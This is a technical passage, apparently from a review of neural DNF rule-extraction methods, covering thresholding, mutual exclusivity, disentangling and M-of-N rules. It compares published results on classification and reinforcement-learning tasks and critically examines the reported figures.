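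They also argue that the extracted rules are more compact than the trees. The average rule was shorter than the average path through a tree in about half of the tasks, mostly the larger ones, although the longest single rule usually came from the neural model. However, the extracted rules are inaccurate on the larger tasks. At 200 species, the short rules score 0.225, while the longer tree paths score 1.000. An unpruned tree for this task isn't especially large, because all birds of a species have identical inputs and the tree needs only one path per species.

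FastLAS ran out of memory on all the shuttle tasks, even with three labels. When several labels can be true at once, it can't narrow down the candidates by requiring a single answer, and their number grows exponentially.

Decision trees without a depth limit had better test scores than the neural DNF model and the ordinary network on every shuttle task, but they were very large. The tree for 3 labels had 1,461 questions and the tree for 22 labels had 11,878, more than one for every three reports in the collection. Baugh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the trees memorised individual reports instead of learning general patterns. In support, they report that limiting the tree for 22 labels to a depth of 15 lowered its test score to 0.565, close to the ordinary network's 0.545.

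But overfitting normally lowers the score on new data, and here the deeper tree had the better test score. Perhaps many test reports contain nearly the same selection of words as some training report, so memorising individual cases raises the test score. In that case, there may be no short set of rules that works well for this data. The neural DNF model for 22 labels had only 66 AND nodes, while even the smaller tree, which scored six times as high, used 2,810 questions.

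## Tasks where exactly one answer must be true

Thresholding reduced accuracy the most in tasks where each input has exactly one right answer, such as identifying a bird's species or choosing a player's next action. Rules for these tasks need *mutual exclusivity*, meaning that exactly one class or action is true for every input. They can fail by making several classes or actions true, or none.

The albatross rules from the introduction are mutually exclusive only for the birds in the data. A bird with a white crown, a yellow bill and spotted wings would satisfy the rules for both the Laysan and the black-footed albatross.

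### Why cross-entropy allows several true classes

Most classifiers learn by minimising a loss called cross-entropy. A function called softmax first turns the raw outputs d₁ to dₙ into shares that add up to 1:

softmax(d)ₖ = exp(dₖ) / (exp(d₁) + … + exp(dₙ))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's share, so it falls as that share approaches 1. Baugh and colleagues give an example with three classes, of which the third is correct:

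| Class | Raw output | Softmax share | tanh | Truth value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | −2 | 0.005 | −0.964 | false |
| second | 1.5 | 0.181 | 0.905 | true |
| third | 3 | 0.813 | 0.995 | true |

Softmax clearly prefers the third class, and the loss is only 0.207. But two outputs are above 0, so two classes count as true.

Softmax depends only on the differences between the outputs. Adding 10 to all three would leave the shares and the loss unchanged but make every class true, and subtracting 10 would make every class false. Minimizing cross-entropy therefore doesn't require the correct class's output to be above 0 and the others to be below it.

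A plain neural DNF model trained this way on 3, 10 and 200 bird species always gave the right species its largest output. Its Jaccard scores were 0.333, 0.100 and 0.005. A model that made every species true for every bird would score the same, at 1/3, 1/10 and 1/200.

A loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question does take the boundary at 0 into account, and it worked for three species. With 200 species, however, a model that outputs "no" for every species is right on 199 of the 200 questions about each bird, so training can converge on that output. The model trained with this loss had an accuracy of 0.005, no better than guessing.

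### A layer that exists only during training

In 2023, Baugh and colleagues solved this problem for the trained network with a model called *neural DNF-EO*, where EO stands for "exactly one". It adds a third layer with one AND node per class. Each node has a weight of −6 for every other class and 0 for its own, so it represents the rule "this class if no other class is true". Training never changes these weights.

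| Classes true before the extra layer | Classes true after it |
|---|---|
| none | all |
| exactly one | the same one |
| two or more | none |

The loss now applies to the outputs of the extra layer. In the example, the inputs to that layer are −0.964, 0.905 and 0.995, and each node has a bias of 6 − 12 = −6. The node for the third class has a raw output of

−6 × (−0.964) − 6 × 0.905 − 6 = −5.65

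The other two nodes have values of −17.40 and −6.19, so no class is true. The third class's share drops to 0.63 and the loss rises from 0.207 to 0.459. If training lowers the second class's original output from 1.5 to −1.5, only the third class is true, and the loss falls to about 0.00002.

Each node in the extra layer leaves out only its own class, so its raw output equals 6 times that class's tanh value plus a number that is the same for all classes. Adding the same number to every class doesn't change the softmax output, so the layer has the same effect on the loss as multiplying the tanh values by 6 and applying softmax directly. Because tanh values stay between −1 and 1, the correct class's value differs most from the others when it is close to 1 and they are all close to −1.

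This strongly encourages exactly one true answer but does not guarantee it. If the second class had a tanh value of 0.1, that class would still count as true, yet the loss would be only about 0.005. However, when Baugh and colleagues removed the extra layer after training, the remaining two layers made exactly one species true for every test bird in all eight tasks.

### Why thresholding undoes it

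After the extra layer is removed, only the values of the weights connect the classes. Training has balanced these values so that when one class's output rises above 0, the others stay below 0. Thresholding replaces the values with 6, −6 and 0, which can push one output above 0 without pushing another below 0.

The search for a cut-off accounts for exclusivity because the Jaccard score penalises extra species. But the search covers only a few networks, and all of them may violate the requirement.

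Keeping the extra layer in the final rules wouldn't help. If thresholding makes two species true, the layer makes both false, which lowers the Jaccard score from 0.5 to 0 when one of them was correct. If thresholding makes every species false, the layer makes them all true. The layer's output can show that there was a mistake, but not which species is correct.

More classes also mean more chances for a mistake. Suppose that each class output has the right truth value with probability 0.9925, independently of the others. With n classes, the probability that all of them are right is 0.9925ⁿ:

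| Classes | Probability that all outputs are right |
|---|---|
| 3 | 97.8% |
| 10 | 92.7% |
| 25 | 82.8% |
| 50 | 68.6% |
| 100 | 47.1% |
| 200 | 22.2% |

This calculation is an illustration, and it uses 0.9925 because that value gives a result close to the score of 0.225 for 200 species. Real outputs are not independent, because they share AND nodes, and the Jaccard score gives partial credit when an answer includes the right species among others. If the outputs were independent, getting all 200 right for 95% of inputs would require each output to be wrong no more than about once in 3,900 inputs.

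Tasks with several labels have less of this problem because a mistake on one label doesn't affect the scores of the others. If each label is right 99.25% of the time, average accuracy per label is 99.25% whether there are 3 labels or 200.

The number of classes only partly explains the drop in score. On the artificial data with 25 classes, the score fell to 0.227. By the same calculation, each output would have been right only about 94% of the time. Either those outputs were individually less reliable than the ones in the illustration, or their mistakes were spread over more of the examples.

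### Probabilities and truth values from the same outputs

The extra layer was designed for classification, where one answer is correct. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a *policy* by playing a game and receiving rewards. The policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The best policy sometimes involves chance, as in the corridor game where the player sees only the walls, and Neural DNF-EO cannot represent such a policy.

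Baugh and colleagues therefore developed *neural DNF-MT* in 2025. It has to meet two requirements. The probabilities of the actions must always add up to 1, and if the best policy involves no chance, exactly one action must be true. The model has the usual AND and OR layers, but the OR layer has a new activation function called mutex-tanh:

mutex-tanh(d)ₖ = 2 × softmax(d)ₖ − 1

Mutex-tanh stretches softmax probabilities from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1. Adding 1 to each value and dividing by 2 recovers the probabilities, which always add up to 1. For the raw outputs −2, 1.5 and 3, mutex-tanh gives −0.989, −0.637 and 0.626.

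At most one mutex-tanh value can be positive, because at most one action can have a probability above one half. The rules can't use these values as truth values, because each one depends on the raw outputs of all the actions, while a rule for one action can use only the AND nodes connected to that action. The rules therefore still depend on the ordinary tanh of each OR node. In the example, the second action counts as true even though its probability is only 0.181.

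An additional loss term brings the two into agreement. For each action, let p be the probability from mutex-tanh, and let q be the ordinary tanh value plus 1, divided by 2. An action counts as true if q is above one half. The term is

−Σ [p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

where the sum runs over all actions. For a given p, it is smallest when q equals p. In the example, it is 3.67, and the second action contributes 2.50 of that because its p is 0.181 and its q is 0.953. Lowering that action's raw output to −1.5 reduces the whole term to 0.23 and makes the action false.

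If the best policy always takes the same action in a given situation, training moves one p towards 1 and the rest towards 0. The q values move the same way, so exactly one action becomes true. If the best policy chose evenly among three actions, each q would approach 1/3 and no action would be true, so plain true-or-false rules cannot represent that policy.

### Thresholding one layer or both

If the policy is deterministic, Baugh and colleagues threshold both layers after pruning. The added loss term makes exclusivity more likely in the trained network, but thresholding can still break it, as it can in neural DNF-EO.

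If the policy involves chance, they threshold only the AND layer. The OR layer keeps mutex-tanh, so the probabilities in the ProbLog rules still add up to 1, whatever thresholding does to the AND nodes. But those probabilities may be wrong, because a distorted AND node sends the wrong truth value to the OR layer.

Baugh and colleagues, from the same group, later used this approach for data with several mutually exclusive classes. They turned only the AND layer into rules and left the output layer probabilistic. This avoids the problem of several classes being true at once, but the rules no longer determine the answer without the numerical weights of the last layer.

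ProbLog programs are also slow to run. One game of blackjack took 2.2 seconds with the extracted program and 0.0006 seconds with the network. In a taxi game, the program did not finish one round within 30 minutes. Baugh and colleagues therefore measured ProbLog policies by running the network after thresholding and the second pruning. Its action probabilities match the program's to three decimal places.

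### Corridors and blackjack

The corridor games gave the best results. When the network received the number of the current cell, the extracted ASP rules reached the goal in the minimum number of steps in all three corridors. When it received only the walls, the rules needed these average numbers of steps:

| Corridor | Trained network | Rules with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cells | 9.34 | 9.61 |
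| 5 cells | 14.21 | 15.36 |
| 11 cells | 17.43 | 17.36 |

Each figure is an average over 16 networks. Only the difference for five cells is clearly larger than the variation between them.

Blackjack was harder. The player sees the sum of their own cards, one of the dealer's cards and whether they hold an ace that can count as 11, and decides whether to take another card. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Baugh and colleagues compared the policies with a reference policy from a textbook:

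| Policy | Win rate | Average result | Situations where the preferred action differs from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 42.94% | −0.050 | |
| Ordinary network | 42.84% | −0.057 | 15.87% |
| Neural DNF-MT | 42.17% | −0.068 | 20.66% |
| Rules | 40.79% | −0.099 | 27.92% |

All policies except the reference chose actions at random according to their probabilities. Extraction lowered the win rate by 1.38 percentage points, about twice the gap between the ordinary network and neural DNF-MT. A player betting one dollar per game would lose about $3 more per 100 games with the rules than with the network they came from.

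The preferred action changed in many more situations than one would expect from this small loss, so many of the changes must concern rare situations or close decisions. Even before extraction, neural DNF-MT's preferred action differed from the reference's in a fifth of situations, yet it won 42.82% of games when it always took that action, almost as many as the reference.

Baugh and colleagues attribute the change in policy to thresholding. They thresholded only the AND layer in this game, so conflicts between true actions cannot be the cause. It must be that either the truth values of the AND nodes changed or the OR layer relied on values between −1 and 1 that thresholding removed.

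### A taxi that never arrives

In the taxi game, the player drives around a five-by-five grid, picks up a passenger and drops them off at a hotel. The player loses 1 point for each step and 10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and earns 20 for a successful delivery. The game stops after 200 steps.

Baugh and colleagues could not find settings that let neural DNF-MT learn this game by playing. They instead trained an ordinary network and then trained neural DNF-MT to copy that network's action probabilities, a method called distillation.

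The average scores suggest that extraction did not reduce performance. With actions chosen at random according to their probabilities, the network scored 7.42 and the rules scored 7.60, a difference within the variation between runs. Baugh and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a drop in performance.

However, the average does not show that some rounds failed completely. With two of the ten sets of rules, some rounds ran out of steps. When the thresholded networks always took their most probable action, they never finished from an average of 3.3 of the 300 starting positions. The game involves no chance after the start, so a taxi that returns to an earlier position under such a policy will repeat the same loop forever. Choosing actions at random lets it escape the loop, which may be why the average score with random choices looks so good.

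If all 300 starting positions are equally likely, the failures affect only 1.1% of rounds. But each failed round loses at least 200 points, so together they lower the average score by more than 2 points. For a real taxi service, the list of starting positions from which passengers never arrive would be more useful than the average score.

The rules are also hard to read because each combination of taxi position, passenger location and destination has its own true-or-false input to the network. Exactly one of the 500 inputs is true at a time, and none represents a simple fact such as "the passenger is in the taxi". An AND node can't build this fact by combining positive inputs, because two of them are never true together. It can only exclude combinations one by one, and one of the printed rules excludes more than 150.

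### Three doors and a choice of one action

Door Corridor is the strictest test of exclusivity. The player sees a three-by-three area and can turn left, turn right, go forward or toggle a door. The network first turns this view into 16 true-or-false facts, and it learns these facts together with the policy. A set of rules succeeds only if it makes exactly one action true at every step and reaches the goal before the step limit.

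Of 32 trained networks, 26 finished the game, and 25 of those produced working rules. All 25 sets of rules needed eight steps, the minimum. The rules from the other network that finished called for turning right and toggling a door at the same time.

In an earlier version of the paper, Baugh and colleagues trained 16 networks. Thresholding ruined three of them by making either several actions or no action true, and the other 13 (81%) gave working rules. The share that survived thresholding was higher in the final version, at 96%, but the share of all trained networks that gave working rules was about the same, at 78%. With so few runs, either difference could be due to chance.

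In the final version, Baugh and colleagues say that the added loss terms help with exclusivity but make training less likely to succeed. One term aligns probabilities and truth values, and two others push the learned facts and the AND nodes towards 1 or −1. In their list of settings, the last two have weights of 0 and 0.000000000000003. If the list describes these runs, only the alignment term, with a weight of 0.001, can have had much effect.

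One of the successful programs has just three rules:

`action(turn_right) :- a_5, a_8.`

`action(forward) :- a_2.`

`action(toggle) :- a_3.`

Baugh and colleagues used a solver to look for a short description of each learned fact in terms of what the player sees. It found that `a_3` is true when a closed door is directly ahead, which is a sensible reason to toggle. But `a_2` is true when the top right corner of the view contains a wall, which coincides with the right time to go forward in this corridor but is not a sensible reason to do so. These descriptions are only one possible set that fits the views in the game.

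The rules don't exclude every conflict. A view with a wall in the top right corner and a closed door directly ahead would make both "forward" and "toggle" true. The program works because the player never sees such a view on the way to the goal.

### Editing the rules by hand

The two altered versions of Door Corridor, in which the player has to toggle the goal, show how a person can restore exclusivity while changing a policy. If the player must toggle the goal from the square in front of it, the program needs one new rule:

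`action(toggle) :- a_1, not a_3, a_12.`

The rule for going forward also gets an extra condition, `not a_1`. The new rule requires `a_1`, so the two rules can never apply together. Without the extra condition, the player might have to go forward and toggle at the same time. The other two rules stay the same. The condition `not a_3` in the new rule is unnecessary, because the original rule for toggling already applies whenever `a_3` is true.

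If the player must stand on the goal and then toggle it, the new rule is:

`action(toggle) :- not a_2, not a_3, not a_11.`

This time the rule for going forward stays the same, and the rule for turning right gets the extra condition `a_11`. The new rule requires `not a_2` and `not a_11`, so it can't conflict with either rule.

Reversing the read-out writes the rules back into the network. In the first edited program, the new rule becomes an AND node. The OR node for "toggle" gets a weight of 6 for this node and keeps its weight of 6 for the node that represents `a_3`. The OR node's bias rises from 0 to 6, so either rule is enough to make the action true.

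The edited networks finished the two versions in eight and nine steps. Running the policy as a network is also faster than running the rules as an ASP program, taking about 0.004 seconds per game instead of 0.025.

The edits use `a_1`, `a_11` and `a_12`, which don't appear in the original three rules, so the editor had to know when these facts were true. The printed programs don't show what they mean. Editing can only combine facts the network has already learned. If a new task depended on something none of the 16 facts captured, the part of the network that produces them would need retraining, because the translation between rules and weights doesn't cover that part.

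## Replacing one neuron by several rules

Thresholding produces a single rule for each AND node, but an entangled node needs several. In 2025, Baugh and colleagues introduced *disentangling*, which replaces each trained AND node with a group of discrete ones. They prove that if the inputs are exactly true or false, a suitable group exists whatever weights the original node has. The nodes in this group have weights of 6, −6 and 0, and at least one of them is true exactly when the original is true, so the original is equivalent to an OR of genuine ANDs.

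### One rule for each true case

The proof constructs the group from one rule for each combination of facts that makes the original node true. Each rule lists the conditions that its combination meets and leaves out those it doesn't.

The entangled node from earlier, with weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6, is true for four combinations. One meets all five conditions, so its rule lists all five. Each of the remaining three fails one of the middle conditions, so its rule lists the other four.

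Every combination that makes the node true satisfies the rule it produced. Conversely, no rule is true when the node is false. Suppose combination x produced a rule and another combination z satisfies it. Then z meets at least the conditions that x meets, so the weights of z's unmet conditions add up to no more than the weights of x's. For x this total is less than half the largest weight, so the same holds for z, and the node is true for z as well.

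### Leaving out as many conditions as possible

This construction produces more rules than necessary. In the example, the rule with all five conditions is redundant, because whenever it is true, the three shorter rules are true too. Baugh and colleagues therefore use a shortcut that finds only the necessary rules without listing every combination.

A rule can leave out a set of conditions if the node would still be true with all of them unmet, which means that their weights add up to less than half the largest weight. This gives the following procedure:

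1. Find the small conditions, whose weights are below half the largest. All other conditions go into every rule.
2. List the sets of small conditions whose weights add up to less than half the largest. Keep a set only if no other condition could join it without breaking the limit.
3. For each set, write a rule with all the node's conditions except those in the set.

In the example, half the largest weight is 3. A rule can leave out one middle condition, with a weight of 2, but not two, with a total of 4. There are three such sets, so there are three rules:

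`c :- not a_1, not a_3, a_4, not a_5.`

`c :- not a_1, not a_2, a_4, not a_5.`

`c :- not a_1, not a_2, not a_3, not a_5.`

Together they are true for the same four combinations as the trained node.

The sets can differ in size. For example, an AND node might have weights 5, 2, 1 and 1 for the facts a, b, c and d, with a limit of 2.5 on the total weight a rule can leave out. Leaving out b gives the rule "a and c and d", and leaving out c and d gives "a and b". A rule can't leave out both b and c, because their weights total 3.

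Disentangling also removes the need for a shared cut-off in the AND layer because it compares each weight only with the largest weight in its own node. It can therefore improve the rules even for nodes that are not entangled.

### Nodes that an OR node negates

If an OR node has a negative weight for the original AND node, negating each new node separately gives the wrong result. In the last example, the original node is false only when both of its rules are false, but an OR of the two negations is true as soon as one rule is false.

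Baugh and colleagues solve this by writing rules for when the original node is false. Each rule now lists a minimal set of failed conditions whose weights add up to at least half the largest weight, which is enough to switch the node off. If a, b, c and d have weights 5, 2, 1 and 1, the rules are "not a", "not b and not c" and "not b and not d". The new nodes then get a positive weight in the OR node.

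The number of rules can depend on whether the OR node needs a node or its negation. The node with weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6 takes three rules when it counts in favour of a class but five when it counts against one. Its negation is true if the first condition fails, if the last fails, or if any two of the middle three fail, and each of the three possible pairs needs its own rule.

### Back into the network

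The new nodes replace the original AND node. Each OR node that had a positive weight for the original gets the same weight for every new node. No extra layer is necessary, because "d if c₁ or c₂" means the same as the two rules "d if c₁" and "d if c₂".

The OR layer's inputs may be far from 1 and −1, so it still goes through thresholding, with either a cut-off of 0 or a sweep. The exception is models with probabilistic outputs. In the programs Baugh and colleagues print for these models, all the rules from one AND node share a head, so the output layer still receives a single truth value for the whole group.

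### Results on ten data sets

Baugh and colleagues compared the two methods on ten data sets. Monk is an artificial puzzle. The others involve predicting breast cancer from medical measurements, recognising poisonous mushrooms, predicting diabetes from health indicators, rating cars, identifying types of forest cover (Covertype), and predicting which genes will be active next in four biological systems. This table gives the average drop in F1 from the trained network to the discrete one:

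| Data set | Lost by thresholding | Lost by disentangling |
|---|---|---|
| Monk | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Breast cancer | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| Mushroom | 0.316 | 0.029 |
| Diabetes | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Car | 0.122 | 0.027 |
| Covertype | 0.036 | 0.043 |
| Flower genes | 0.085 | 0.007 |
| Budding yeast | 0.159 | 0.007 |
| Fission yeast | 0.141 | 0.013 |
| Mammalian cell cycle | 0.045 | 0.005 |

Averaged over the ten data sets, the loss falls from 0.106 to 0.016. The improvement is largest where thresholding did the most damage.

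Covertype is the only data set on which disentangling did worse. Baugh and colleagues suggest this is because the task is more complex and because a hidden network supplies the facts, so the new nodes are not guaranteed to match the old ones. There was probably also little to gain, since only one of the 47 AND nodes in their printed Covertype program needed more than one rule.

The difference of 0.007 may not be real, however, because the standard errors of the two figures are 0.003 and 0.004. The paper also gives F1 scores of 0.859 for the Covertype network and 0.823 for the disentangled rules, a loss of 0.036, which is the figure it lists for thresholding. If someone swapped the two entries by mistake, disentangling was better on all ten data sets. The breast cancer figures don't match either. The separate scores for that data set rise from 0.718 for the network to 0.765 for the rules.

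When the inputs are true-or-false facts, splitting an AND node cannot change its truth value, so any loss must come from pruning, from turning the outputs of the AND nodes into exactly 1 or −1, or from thresholding the OR layer. On Monk, the loss seems to come from a single run. The average loss of 0.008 equals its standard error, as it would if 17 of the 18 runs lost nothing and the other lost about 0.14.

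### Shorter than a decision tree

Splitting nodes adds rules, so it could make the result harder to read. Baugh and colleagues checked this by comparing the number of rules with the number of branches in a decision tree for the same data:

| Data set | Rules | Tree branches | F1 of rules | F1 of tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | 4 | 49 | 0.992 | 0.877 |
| Breast cancer | 5 | 18 | 0.765 | 0.766 |
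| Mushroom | 4 | 18 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 31,394 | 0.861 | 0.871 |
| Car | 26 | 109 | 0.935 | 0.959 |
| Covertype | 39 | 868 | 0.823 | 0.914 |
| Flower genes | 27 | 582 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Budding yeast | 48 | 1,521 | 0.993 | 0.972 |
| Fission yeast | 22 | 393 | 0.987 | 0.954 |
| Mammalian cell cycle | 22 | 424 | 0.994 | 0.950 |

The rules are also short, averaging 1.8 to 4.4 conditions. They are less accurate than the trees on six data sets, although the difference on breast cancer is only 0.001.

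The counts make the rules look better than they are. The diabetes tree is so large that probably nobody limited its growth, and a smaller tree might have scored about as well. For the gene data, a single tree apparently predicted all the genes at once, which requires a separate branch for each combination of answers, whereas a rule list can handle each gene separately. The tree's average path for budding yeast has 10.9 questions, while the printed rules for any one gene use at most six facts. For Car and Covertype, the count covers only the AND layer and leaves out the probabilities that determine the final answer.

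The Optimal Sparse Decision Tree, which searches for small, accurate trees, is a fairer comparison. It makes only yes-or-no predictions from yes-or-no inputs, so the comparison covers two data sets. On Monk, the tree had seven branches and a perfect score, while the rule set had four rules and scored 0.992. On Mushroom, the tree averaged 3.4 branches, slightly fewer than the number of rules, but scored only 0.893.

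### Learning cut-offs for numbers

Age and blood sugar are numbers, but a rule needs true-or-false facts. Baugh and colleagues let the network learn where to draw the line. Each numerical feature x gets several cut-offs, and training adjusts them together with the weights. A cut-off t produces the fact

p = tanh((x − t) / T)

which counts as true when x is greater than t. The number T, called the temperature, falls during training and stays between 1 and 0.1. Suppose x is 0.5 above the cut-off. At T = 1 the fact has a value of 0.46, and a small change in t still changes it noticeably. At T = 0.1 the value is 0.9999, close enough to 1 for the logic to work.

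After training, each fact is a readable inequality, such as "feature 7 is greater than 4.72", but it concerns only one feature. A hidden network can learn a fact such as "x is greater than y" directly, while rules with fixed cut-offs can only approximate it in steps. However, facts learned by a hidden network, like those in Door Corridor, need a separate search for a description, which may fail. The breast cancer and diabetes models used learned cut-offs, and the Covertype model used a hidden network.

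A readable condition can still be useless. In Baugh and colleagues' breast cancer program, the first rule predicts the positive class if feature 0 is above −269.8 but not above 186.8 and feature 1 is not above 58.7. If the features are in the order of the published data set, feature 0 is age in years and feature 1 is body mass index. The rule then applies to practically everyone, a mistake that is at least easy to see in this form. One possible cause is that tanh is almost flat far from zero, so a cut-off far outside the range of the data gets hardly any gradient and stays there.

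### Forty-five rules for one neuron

Disentangling preserves a node's logic, but the result can be very long. For example, an AND node might have one weight of 6 and ten weights of 1. It stays true as long as the weights of the failed conditions total less than 3, half the largest weight. The node is therefore true when the first condition and at least eight of the other ten hold. Disentangling turns this into 45 rules of nine conditions each, one for each way to choose the two conditions that may fail.

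The number of rules grows quickly. If a node has one weight of 21 and twenty weights of 1, any ten of the conditions with weight 1 can fail. This gives 184,756 rules, and the search must check more than 600,000 sets to find them. Baugh and colleagues confirm that the running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs a node uses, and they stopped their timing test at 180 seconds. They point out that this slows only the translation, not the training, and that pruning helps by reducing the number of inputs per node.

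Even small nodes can produce repetitive rules. In the budding yeast program, the rules for one gene amount to "at least four of these six conditions", which takes 15 rules to write as ANDs. No single AND node can represent this, because an AND node is never true when its most heavily weighted condition fails. The network therefore needs several nodes to represent it, and a reader has to recognise the pattern in the resulting list.

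### M-of-N rules

An M-of-N rule requires at least M of its N conditions to be true. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes a way to get such rules from trained networks.

They compared it with what they call the subset method, which looks for sets of inputs whose weights are large enough to switch a neuron on and writes a rule for each set. Disentangling is similar, but looks for sets of conditions that a rule can leave out. The number of rules also grew quickly with the subset method. Saito and Nakano, who published a version in 1988, allowed no more than four conditions per rule and still got over 400 rules for one output neuron. Towell and Shavlik noticed that many of the rules from their own version were fragments of M-of-N rules, so they decided to search for M-of-N rules directly.

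Their neurons have outputs between 0 and 1, and a neuron switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a bias. The method has six steps:

1. Group the inputs of each neuron by weight, merging the closest groups until all groups are at least 0.25 apart.
2. Replace each weight by the average of its group.
3. Drop the groups that don't matter. These are groups that can never decide whether the neuron switches on, and groups that no training example needs.
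4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain only the biases, with a steeper activation function that pushes outputs towards 0 or 1.
5. Write each neuron as a rule that compares a weighted count of true inputs with the bias.
6. Where possible, rewrite the rule without weights.

Towell and Shavlik's conference paper *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* illustrates the method with a neuron that has seven inputs, A to G, and a bias of about 11. After averaging, A, C and F each have a weight of 6.1 and the other four each have a weight of 1.1. Shavlik (1992), in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, shows that those four never affect whether the neuron activates. If at most one of A, C and F is true, the sum is at most 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5, which is too low to activate it. If at least two are true, the sum is at least 12.2, which is enough. The neuron therefore becomes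 the rule "at least two of A, C and F".

Two groups can matter at the same time. One of the examples in the 1993 paper is a neuron that switches on if

5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) > 10

Step 6 turns this into three rules: "at least two of B, C, D and E", "at least one of B, C, D and E and at least two of X, Y and Z", and "all of X, Y and Z". Using only ANDs would take 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 rules. If step 6 would produce more than five rules, the program keeps the version with weights.

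Averaging weights can change a node's logic. Suppose a semi-symbolic AND node has weights 5.9, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.6, so the limit on the total weight of failed conditions is 2.95. The two conditions with weight 1.4 can both fail, because their weights total 2.8, but one of them and the condition with weight 1.6 cannot, because their weights total 3.0. Averaging the three smaller weights gives each condition a weight of about 1.47, so any two of the three can fail. The resulting rule is shorter but wrong for two of the 16 input combinations.

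Retraining the biases can make up for some of these errors. It happens after the weights are final, and the remaining steps only rewrite the neuron in another form. The semi-symbolic pipeline instead fine-tunes before thresholding, so thresholding can undo the improvement.

### How accurate the M-of-N rules were

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems about DNA. One was to recognise promoters, short sequences that start the expression of a gene, in 106 stretches of 57 letters. The other was to find splice junctions, the borders between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out, in 1,000 stretches of 60 letters. They translated rules from biology textbooks and papers into a network, rather than starting from random weights, and then trained it on examples. The original rules were right on only 50% of the promoter examples and 61% of the splice-junction examples.

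The error rates appear in a bar chart, and the text gives the results of significance tests. The accuracy of the M-of-N rules did not differ significantly from that of the network on either problem. On promoters, the M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate than every other method in the comparison, including C4.5 and the subset method. On splice junctions, they were about as accurate as C4.5.

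The M-of-N rules had a fidelity on the training examples of 99% for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. The subset method reached 87% and 86%, with far more rules. It produced 322 rules for promoters, even with a limit on the search that reduced the number. The M-of-N program printed for promoters has nine rules, extracted from a network with about 3,000 connections. But five of them contain weighted sums, and Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky".

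In an early version of the experiments, the rules did better than the networks on new examples. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to the networks overfitting, since dropping groups of small weights removes chance patterns learned from the training data. When they changed the training to reduce overfitting, the networks improved, the rules stayed about the same, and the rules' advantage was no longer significant.

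In the second of the artificial MONK's problems, the right answer is "yes" if exactly two of six conditions are true. Expressing this with plain ANDs takes 15 rules of six conditions each, but it takes only one M-of-N rule, "at least two of the six, and not at least three". Towell and Shavlik started their networks from 15 faulty versions of this definition. Whenever the method found a complete solution, it found exactly this rule. With seven of the faulty versions, though, the network could not learn its training data, so there was nothing useful to extract.

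The method depends on the weights falling into a few groups. Networks built from rules tend to have such weights, because a rule's conditions all start with similarly strong connections and all other connections start weak. Networks that start from random weights usually don't, which Towell and Shavlik name as a main limitation.

### Trading length against error

A longer rule can match a neuron more closely, so choosing a shorter one means deciding how much error to accept. *NN2Rules* plots this trade-off for whole rule lists, from an empty list, which classifies every example as negative, to the full list. The paper also suggests comparing a list's length with the number of distinct positive examples in the training data. Memorising each of those examples as a rule would produce a list of that length, so a longer list hardly summarises anything.

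Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, built the choice into the search for M-of-N rules. They measure the complexity of a rule by the number of conditions it would have if written out as plain ANDs:

M × (number of ways to choose M conditions out of N)

"At least eight of ten" has a complexity of 8 × 45 = 360. They take the logarithm of this number and divide it by the logarithm of the highest possible complexity, so that the result C lies between 0 and 1. The best rule is the one with the lowest value of

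E + βC

where E is the share of inputs on which the rule and the neuron disagree. A higher β favours shorter rules.

To keep the search manageable, the method sorts a neuron's inputs by the size of their weights. For each N, it takes only the N inputs with the largest weights and tries every M. This can miss the best rule if the inputs are correlated, but it is fast. On a small network for rating cars, an exhaustive search took half an hour to find rules that were 87.3% accurate. The M-of-N search took one second to find slightly simpler rules that were 85.4% accurate.

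For one neuron in a network that classifies pictures of clothing, three values of β gave three rules:

| Rule | Conditions when written out | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 13 | 6,435 | 0.025 |
| 3 of 4 | 12 | 0.043 |
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0.13 |

Most of the first rule's complexity adds very little accuracy. Odense and d'Avila Garcez print the errors with a percent sign, but the numbers are probably fractions, so 0.025 would mean 2.5%. I infer this because elsewhere they give an error of "0.013%" for a final layer, while their results table lists an accuracy of 98.7% for the same kind of layer.

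The final layer of a network was the easiest to describe. In a network for recognising handwritten digits, the most accurate rules for this layer agreed with it 99.6% of the time and had an average complexity score of 0.7. Since each output neuron had 128 inputs, that score corresponds to roughly 10²⁷ conditions when written out. A small penalty on length reduced the score to 0.06, or a few hundred conditions, and agreement fell only to 98.7%. These percentages are less impressive than they look because each output neuron stands for one of ten digits, so a rule that is never true would agree with it about 90% of the time.

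The hidden layers were much harder to describe with rules. Even with no penalty for complexity, the search often found no accurate M-of-N rule. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think that many inputs to these neurons are too weak individually to be included in a rule but together have a large effect on the output. Odense reached the same conclusion in his thesis, where generally only the final layer had rules that were both simple and accurate.

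## Making weights discrete during training

Disentangling and M-of-N rules both fit logic to a network that is already trained. Another way to avoid a damaging conversion is to train the network so that its weights end up at or near the permitted values, leaving little or nothing for the conversion to change. However, restricting a network to a few values may make it harder to train, so that it loses accuracy during training instead of during conversion.

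### Penalties on in-between values

The mildest approach adds a penalty for each weight w to the training loss:

|w| × (6 − |w|)

The penalty is 0 when w is 0, 6 or −6, and peaks at 9 when w is 3 or −3. Beyond ±6 the product is negative and would reward ever larger weights, so a working version uses its absolute value.

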